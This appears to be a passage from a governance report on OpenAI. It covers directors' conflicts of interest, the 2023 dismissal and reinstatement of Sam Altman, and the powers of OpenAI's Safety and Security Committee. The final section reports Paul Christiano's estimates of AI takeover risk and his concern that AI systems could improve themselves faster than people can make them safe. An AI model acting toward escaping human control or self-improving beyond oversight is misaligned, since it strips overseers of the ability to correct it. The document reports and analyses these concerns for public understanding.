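Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on these claims, because unresolved parts of the lawsuit about competition law would otherwise delay an appeal. As of August 2026, the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. The judge had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The xAI appeal mentioned in some news reports that summer concerned a separate lawsuit about trade secrets, according to IBTimes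 Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

Musk lost, but the lawsuit exposed far more damaging material than anything Zilis is known to have given him. He used discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, to obtain private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017. Brockman wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Brockman also revealed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. In *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quotes her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

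The judge let Musk sue over the trust because he had donated to OpenAI, not because he had been a director. His early donations therefore gave him a lawful way to obtain OpenAI's private papers through discovery, which also exposed his own messages.

### Other directors with competing ties

Several people with access to OpenAI's board, including Zilis, had ties to competitors. The table includes ties that became a problem only after the person joined.

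| Person or company | Competing tie | What OpenAI knew | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Ran Tesla, which was developing its own AI | Public from the start | He resigned in February 2018 |
| Shivon Zilis | Worked for Musk and had children with him | The job from the start, the children from July 2022 | She left in 2023, when Musk started a competitor |
| Holden Karnofsky | Married Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic | Their engagement was public in 2017 | He left the board in 2021 |
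| Reid Hoffman | Co-founded Inflection AI and sat on Microsoft's board | Public | He left the board in March 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, which owns the chatbot app Poe | Public | He kept his seat |
| Microsoft (observer) | Sold AI products of its own | Public | It gave up the seat in July 2024 |

No public evidence shows that any of them leaked OpenAI's board secrets. But the public has seen far more of the private messages between Musk and Zilis than of anything the others wrote, so a leak by one of the others could more easily have gone unnoticed.

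In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. This was an early case of a funder obtaining a board seat for an outside overseer, and Open Philanthropy hoped to use it to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher. The obvious worry then was that he would be too friendly to OpenAI's staff. Then the Amodeis left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and the same family tie connected him to a competitor. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Anthropic launched, and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Open Philanthropy was unusually candid, but a disclosure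 made when a director joins can't cover where the director's relatives will work four years later. A board would need to ask directors about such ties again every year, and whenever senior staff leave to start a competitor.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had strong reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, as he had covered its salaries and running costs when Musk withheld money in 2017 and helped lead the first round of investment in its for-profit subsidiary. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing a chatbot, but he stayed on OpenAI's board for about another year. He said he was leaving to avoid conflicts with investments in companies that used OpenAI's technology. Inflection released its chatbot two months later. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board throughout, so he owed a duty of loyalty to both companies when Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

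Adam D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018 while he was chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website. Quora later launched Poe, an app that gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and lets them build their own. In November 2023, OpenAI announced a similar way to build custom chatbots. Quora was now a competitor of OpenAI as well as a customer, which gave D'Angelo a conflict of interest. A director in his position could learn about a new product early enough to prepare a response, and there is no public record of whether he left the room when the board discussed such products.

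Eleven days after that announcement, D'Angelo and three other directors fired Altman. Some people suspected that D'Angelo was protecting Poe, but the other three had no stake in it, and he could not have removed Altman without them. The suspicion still did some damage, because critics can easily dismiss a decision when an overseer who made it has a competing business, even if the reasons for it were good.

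OpenAI had a formal rule on conflicts of interest. When it announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule addressed the risk that directors would put OpenAI's profits ahead of its mission, but it did not cover directors who would gain if a competitor did well, as Hoffman would through his stake in Inflection and D'Angelo through his in Quora.

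### Microsoft's observer

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by November 2023, but it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. After he returned, Microsoft received an observer seat on the board, filled by its executive Dee Templeton, which gave it a chance to learn of such decisions earlier.

Microsoft's observer seat probably gave it few new technical secrets, because it already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held broad contractual rights to its technology. But board discussions could have revealed, for example, OpenAI's negotiating position towards Microsoft or its plans to work with other cloud companies. As with Eric Schmidt at Apple, the board could have kept this information from Microsoft only by holding many discussions without its observer.

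Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. It said the new board had made enough progress that it no longer needed an observer, but competition authorities in Europe and the United States were also examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Later that month, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. OpenAI decided to have no observers and said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. OpenAI can choose what to tell them at those meetings, and they no longer hear disagreements among its directors.

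## The independent directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive

Unlike Microsoft's observer, who could listen but not vote, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had full votes on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company. As independent directors, they held no shares in the company. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018. Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), joined in 2021. In November 2023 they and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats.

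No other case tests so directly whether independent directors with full formal power can check the head of an AI company.

### What Toner and McCauley say they did not know

Toner's best-known complaint is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning the board. She told a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, then a fellow director, supports her account, having testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

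The omission probably looks worse now than it did at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. A manager could honestly have thought the release too minor to mention. But if managers tell the board only what they consider important, the board cannot correct them when they misjudge what is important.

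Toner's other examples concern safety more directly. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, a panel separate from the board of directors, to review risky models before release. In a video deposition covered by Local News Matters, Toner said she learned after the release of GPT-4 that Microsoft had released a version without the panel's approval. She also said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the panel's review, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one.

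Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the panel, according to Futurism. This model, too, was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. If he didn't, he misled a senior executive about a safety check, which would be serious even if the model was harmless.

On the podcast, Toner also accused Altman of hiding from the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said he several times gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* has the transcript. In her deposition, McCauley similarly described "buckets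 of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff, and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Toner conceded that Altman could find an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident. The directors lost trust in him because the incidents kept happening. It is sensible to judge someone by a pattern over several years, but that pattern is hard to convey to employees or investors who have not seen the incidents.

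### Evidence from Sutskever and Murati

The independent directors got their strongest evidence from two of Altman's senior colleagues. One was Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, who had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Toner testified that the board's decision began when Sutskever confided in her.

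Sutskever described what happened next in a deposition on 1 October 2025. D'Angelo, or perhaps all three independent directors together, asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them. He produced a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

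Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The board therefore had a source of information that the chief executive did not control, which economic models suggest a board needs. However, much of the information was second-hand. The memo contained a claim that Y Combinator, a startup incubator that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Toner later went further and said on the podcast that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, the incubator's co-founder, has said that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'".

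The memo's account of GPT-4 Turbo was also second-hand. Sutskever relied on Murati and did not ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. By 2025 Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel. He told the lawyers he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and described second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

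The independent directors did not investigate much further. They discussed the evidence intensively for several weeks but told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them from dismissing him once he found out. This secrecy meant that they could not ask most of the people who might have confirmed or corrected what they had heard.

### Toner's paper on costly signals

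Toner's own conduct became an issue in the same weeks. In October 2023, CSET published a paper she had co-written about costly signals, which are statements or actions that a government or company can't go back on without harming itself. For example, a company that publicly promises to test its models risks its reputation if it breaks the promise. Toner and her co-authors wanted to help policymakers judge whether AI developers mean what they say.

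One of the paper's three case studies covered how companies develop and release language models. In it, Toner and her co-authors wrote that Anthropic had sent a costly signal by holding back its Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. They wrote that the delay showed the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. They also cited criticism of how easily users could get around the safety protections on OpenAI's products.

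Altman told Toner that he was concerned about the paper's content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. His concern was reasonable, because a regulator might give more weight to criticism from a sitting director than to the same criticism from an outside academic. Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by then, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving.

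The paper does not look like a leak. Toner wrote it in her research job, and Altman reportedly objected to its content and timing, not to the disclosure of any secret. The Delaware cases suggest that directors may criticise their company using public information. Whether a director should publicly compare the company unfavourably with a competitor is more a question of judgement than of confidentiality. Toner could have asked her co-authors to leave OpenAI out or told the other directors in advance what the paper would contain. Either would have been easy and would have deprived Altman of an argument.

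OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy later hinted at a motive when she questioned Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and about the marriage of its former leader, Holden Karnofsky, to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. If ties this indirect made someone a rival, much of the small AI safety field would count as rivals. The ties do not show that Toner gave Anthropic anything, but they explain why managers who already distrusted her might read the paper as partisan.

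Toner thinks the paper's content had nothing to do with the dismissal. She said what mattered was that Altman "started lying to other board members" after the paper was published, to push her out. The Wall Street Journal reported that directors compared notes and concluded that he had given one of them the misleading impression that another wanted Toner to go. The notes are not public. Sutskever had supported her removal at one point, so exactly what Altman said, and about whom, would matter a great deal.

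The directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal in late October, when this happened, so the paper cannot have started those discussions, though it may have made the directors hurry. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the board would have split three to three and his opponents would have lost their majority.

### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

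On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman of their decision in a video call. OpenAI (2023) then announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The announcement contained no examples. The board appointed Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. Three more people left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

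Altman's supporters quickly gave the staff their own explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Altman has claimed that he meant to accept the dismissal until other people fought back. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI #16* that a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gives a different account.

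The directors also met OpenAI's executives, who told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and said so even more bluntly than that. She could have been right in principle, since directors loyal to a nonprofit's mission might conclude that an AI company was too dangerous to continue. Sutskever accepted that she could be right in extreme circumstances, but thought she was definitely wrong at the time. The directors had not told the staff of any danger that would justify destroying the company.

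By Sunday 19 November, Murati, the interim chief executive, was championing Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Trial exhibits show that she was in touch with both sides. When Altman texted her asking whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She testified that she feared the company "completely blowing up". Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought that the documents mostly made Murati's own story more confusing. She may have both believed what she had told the directors about Altman and thought that the company would collapse without him.

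The board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). A merger would probably have put Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in charge of both companies. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said that the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles", that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Toner had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed his account, and without minutes or messages it is impossible to tell whose is more accurate.

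The proposal had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which had a "merge and assist" clause for helping a competitor that came close to building very advanced AI safely. Tech Brew reports that Amodei had pressed for the clause when he worked at OpenAI, and that his notes show he later found Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. But the talks strengthened suspicions that the directors favoured Anthropic. A board may lawfully negotiate with a competitor, but if Toner did propose the merger a month after praising Anthropic in print, many employees would have found it hard to see her as neutral.

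Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop. Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement and later said he wanted to save the company from destruction. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return.

The settlement also changed who would oversee Altman. Taylor became chair, Summers joined, and D'Angelo was the only member of the old board guaranteed a seat on the new one (Fortune, 2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called these suggestions. Microsoft had no board seat at the time, yet it seems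 to have had more say over the new directors than Toner or McCauley would have over Altman.

### Whether confidentiality cost the board its case

The directors' silence made Altman's return much easier. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not explain themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the directors meant well but were wrong to dismiss Altman. He argued that even if the decision had been right, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation.

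The duty of confidentiality does not fully explain the silence, because the four directors were a majority of the board and could have authorised a fuller statement. They could have mentioned the Startup Fund or GPT-4 Turbo without revealing anything a competitor could use.

The directors had other reasons for caution. Murati and Sutskever had spoken to them in confidence, and the screenshots would have been easy to trace. Toner said in 2024 that the two executives had since tried to play down what they told the board. Murati might have disowned the evidence if the directors had published it while she was arguing for Altman's return. The directors had not verified all of the evidence, and one disproved accusation could have discredited the rest. Sutskever complained in court of "legal advice that wasn't very good", but the advice is not public.

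A fuller explanation might have failed anyway. Toner says she has withheld a lot of detail that would take a long time to explain and involve other people, but no more shocking secret. Employees who feared for their jobs might not have changed their minds over an undisclosed fund and a skipped review. But by explaining more, the directors could at least have given people who were undecided a reason to wait.

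Confidentiality restricted what Toner could say even more after she left the board, when she could no longer help authorise disclosures. In November 2023, Reuters reported that a letter from employees to the board about a breakthrough called Q* had contributed to Altman's dismissal. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner called this "totally false". She said the directors knew about the research but never received such a letter. She had not corrected the story earlier because the research was confidential, and she felt free to do so only after OpenAI had released models based on it. As a result, many people had a false idea of why she voted to dismiss Altman for more than a year.

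### How the directors' account became public

Toner and McCauley began to explain themselves in May 2024, about six months after they left, with an article in The Economist arguing that AI companies should not govern themselves. They wrote that senior leaders had privately accused Altman of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying". Toner's podcast interview came out the same week. Much of the remaining detail emerged through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

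| When | Route | Who spoke, and in what position | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Company announcement | Four sitting directors, acting as the board | Altman had not been "consistently candid" |
| May 2024 | Article and podcast | Toner and McCauley, by choice, after leaving | The ChatGPT launch, the Startup Fund, the executives' complaints |
| 2025 | Podcast | Toner, by choice | The Q* story was false |
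| October 2025 | Deposition | Sutskever, under oath, after leaving | The 52-page memo, its second-hand sources, the merger talks |
| May 2026 | Trial | Toner, McCauley and Murati by video and Sutskever in person, all under oath | Microsoft's unapproved release, GPT-4 Turbo, the board's view of the crisis |

No director in the table gave confidential material to the press while still on the board. Toner and McCauley went public once they had no internal channel left. On the podcast, Toner gave only a few examples and said she could not share them all. By the tests set out at the start of this report, their disclosures look much more like an attempt to inform the public than to help a competitor. They described Altman's behaviour and OpenAI's safety processes but did not reveal product plans.

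Musk, who owns the competitor xAI, still benefited from the former directors' testimony. His lawyers played Toner's deposition to the jury and used the testimony against Altman. This did not require Toner to sympathise with Musk, because courts can compel witnesses to testify, and any honest record of a dispute between a board and a chief executive is useful to someone who later sues the company. OpenAI could at least object and question the witnesses, which it could not have done with a private leak.

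Testimony also corrected the former directors' account. Toner had described executives with documents and grave concerns, but only questioning under oath established how much of Sutskever's memo relied on one colleague's word. The jury did not have to decide who was right about the dismissal because it found that Musk had brought his claims too late.

### Altman's defence and the WilmerHale review

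Altman denied the general accusation of dishonesty at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Musk's lawyer said that Altman's business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. Musk's lawyers also brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, such as the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman's general statement about his honesty does not establish what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo or what he told other directors about Toner.

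Altman's stronger defence is the review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

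Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers relied on the review when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Marcus objected in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that this answered an argument the old board had never made. The directors had complained about candour and never claimed that an immediate danger forced them to act.

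Marcus is mostly right, because a loss of trust can itself be a safety problem. Even a director who thinks no current model is dangerous can worry about a chief executive who misreports safety reviews, since the board would not find out when a model was dangerous. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this. It may well be that no product frightened the directors and that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them about products. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board candid and complete information about safety risks.

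Parts of the review favour the old board. WilmerHale found that the November announcement accurately described the directors' reasons and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, set a stricter standard at the trial. He testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about whether it needed one, a nonprofit board could not accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, whom Musk was paying $1,500 an hour, was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

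The review has two weaknesses as evidence. Taylor and Summers chaired the committee that oversaw it, and they owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, although they noted that the old board had asked them to serve. Outsiders also cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Toner and McCauley complained that employees, the press and the public had never seen the report, and The New Yorker later reported that the investigation had produced no written report.

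Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". This is weak evidence of how he treated their predecessors, because an executive who has just been reinstated after being dismissed for lack of candour has a strong reason to be careful with the next board.

### Why the dismissal failed

Sutskever defended the dismissal at the trial, arguing that a company cannot reach a grand goal if its executives lack correct information. But he also testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced in board matters. IMD, a business school, published a commentary that week on the affair's "desperate amateurishness".

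The directors had no plan for the days after the announcement, although D'Angelo and McCauley had each served for about five years and D'Angelo ran his own company. They could have obtained signed statements from Murati and Sutskever, prepared Microsoft, or suspended Altman while an outside law firm investigated. They avoided these steps because each would have increased the risk that Altman found out early. A suspension would have had the fewest drawbacks, since they could have announced it as suddenly as the dismissal and then taken time to examine the evidence.

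The directors' independence from management also hurt them, because it left them distant from the staff and with few allies inside the company. Sutskever said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, though he said they seemed to have some familiarity with OpenAI's operations. If the chief scientist, who sat on the same board, rarely dealt with them, most employees probably knew little about them.

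Toner offers a different explanation, that many employees were afraid. She says they had seen Altman retaliate against critics and believed they had to choose between his immediate return and the end of OpenAI. Some also expected to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employees' shares. Taylor replied that over 95% of the staff had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

It is hard to know how much fear contributed, but Sutskever's signature shows that the 95% does not measure trust in Altman. He had recently written 52 pages on Altman's dishonesty, and he signed because he did not want the company to collapse. Other employees could have signed for the same reason, or for money or loyalty, without having an opinion on whether Altman had misled the board.

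Microsoft's offer probably decided the outcome, because it let employees move as a group to a company already equipped to continue their work. Without it, those who resigned would have risked their pay and the chance to keep working together. The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not make employees stay and work for that person. Better preparation and a fuller explanation would have won the directors more support, perhaps enough to negotiate a more independent inquiry or to keep a safety specialist on the board. They would still have had a poor chance of keeping Altman out.

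In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors who had led large organisations joined it. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which would give someone in Murati's position another way to raise concerns. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she was worried because the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". When Toner was deposed, she was still concerned about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board.

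## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. That September it reorganised the committee without him and appointed Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee gave OpenAI's directors a way to deal with a dangerous model without dismissing the chief executive.

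### How the committee survived the restructuring

The committee's powers come from a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which all the nonprofit's directors approved. OpenAI has not published the resolution, although Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and AI safety campaigners that follows OpenAI's restructuring, has asked it to.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit devoted to philanthropy. Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier report that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

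The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected to separating OpenAI's nonprofit from the company. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company. In October 2025 both attorneys general dropped their opposition in return for commitments from OpenAI, several of which concern the committee.

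### What the California memorandum gives the committee

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require measures to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if the model stays within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so managers cannot limit the committee's power by loosening them.

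The halting power refers only to releases. But a company can train and test a model for months before releasing it, or use it only internally. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", so it could argue that a pause in training is one of the measures it may require. Managers could reply that, under the memorandum, halting a release is the strongest measure available.

The foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to give the attorney general a copy but does not have to publish it. Outsiders therefore don't know which actions the right covers, or whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing.

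The right to information belongs mainly to the chair, who can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. If managers hide a failed test from the directors, the chair will not learn of it this way either. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting a failed test or an incident to the committee.

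The memorandum sets few rules on the committee's membership. The chair must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. The memorandum does not set a minimum number of members, require expertise in safety, or bar other members from sitting on both boards. One more foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year but did not have to join the committee.

The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but does not need permission. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which the foundation's board could give up. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

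The attorney general's office can also question the company's senior managers, who must be available to meet it every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, who must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require such meetings with the safety committee, so the attorney general could hear about safety mostly from the managers the committee is supposed to check.

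### Why Kolter sits only on the foundation's board

When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Someone who sits on both boards therefore has no legal conflict when voting on a dangerous model, but might approve a revenue target and have to judge the model that is supposed to meet it on the same day.

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter is not responsible for the company's profits, which makes it easier for him to recommend an expensive delay.

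The separation is incomplete because the foundation owns 26% of the company. Not For Private Gain valued this stake at close to $200 billion, and the foundation's charitable work depends on it. A long delay to an important model could reduce what the foundation can give away, so even a director who serves only the foundation has some financial reason to let a release proceed.

Kolter is an observer on the company's board, so he cannot vote there. But his position is stronger than that of most observers, because he is entitled to the same regular information as a director and his committee can stop a release without asking the company's board.

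Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not on the company's board, so every other member of his committee sat on both boards. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A decision goes through these steps:

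1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI research.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees, assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and recommends safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone designated to act instead, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The committee can ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.

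It is unclear whether the committee must approve every model or only steps in when it chooses. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases. Kolter has spoken in court of a "final review", which suggests that the committee routinely looks at some models. If every release needs its approval, the committee can wait until it has the evidence; otherwise, it needs to hear about a model early enough to step in.

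OpenAI had last updated the framework, its main safety policy, in April 2025, before the restructuring. When Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026, it still did not include the committee's power to halt a release, which was the strongest check on the chief executive's decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the first, the Preparedness Framework. The new policy largely covers models OpenAI releases to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only if it breaks the weaker policy. The committee's power to halt a release does not depend on either policy, but its members need the test results that the policies require staff to produce.

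### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported instead that he would be a director of both.

His appointment gave the foundation a second director who is not on the company's board, about a month before the deadline. That satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's memorandum refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone who was already serving in October 2025. Insisting on this would be odd, though, because a newcomer has fewer ties to the company.

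Christiano has had jobs on several sides of the industry:

- *OpenAI.* He led its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.
- *Anthropic.* He was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, and left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.
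- *The US government.* He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor, which evaluates advanced models.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and he had left that role more than two years earlier, though it still makes him look a little aligned with a rival. His four years at OpenAI could just as easily raise the concern that he is too friendly to management.

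His government job is the more serious conflict because he still has it. Without restrictions, an OpenAI director could have helped the government judge OpenAI's models and seen confidential evaluations of its competitors' models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps him out of future evaluations of competitors' models, but he would still know anything he learned about those models before it began.

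Recusal also deprives the government of one of its best-qualified evaluators for that work. It does not restrict his role at OpenAI, where he can take part fully in the committee.

### What Christiano has said in public

In the statement he published on joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and called these subjective estimates. He was particularly worried that AI systems might soon do all AI research and improve themselves faster than people could make them safe. He thought companies could reduce the risk by slowing development when necessary and by sharing evidence about how well their safeguards work. He was encouraged that the committee's other members, the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues seriously.

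By November he was more worried. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that AI would be much better than humans at almost everything within a year if companies did not slow down. His committee exists to notice when things start to go wrong, but he thought risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for that.

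*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board member recommended that AI companies immediately stop improving their training algorithms. He argued that the improvements were too easy to steal, and that whoever stole them could race ahead if the company later slowed down for safety. He said better security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view.

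Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and he did not reveal what anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic thought of a pause. This helps protect confidential discussions and lets him speak without his colleagues' approval. But people still connect his remarks with his position, as Constantin's headline shows. If someone who reads OpenAI's board papers sounds alarmed, investors or regulators may reasonably suspect that the papers contain something alarming.

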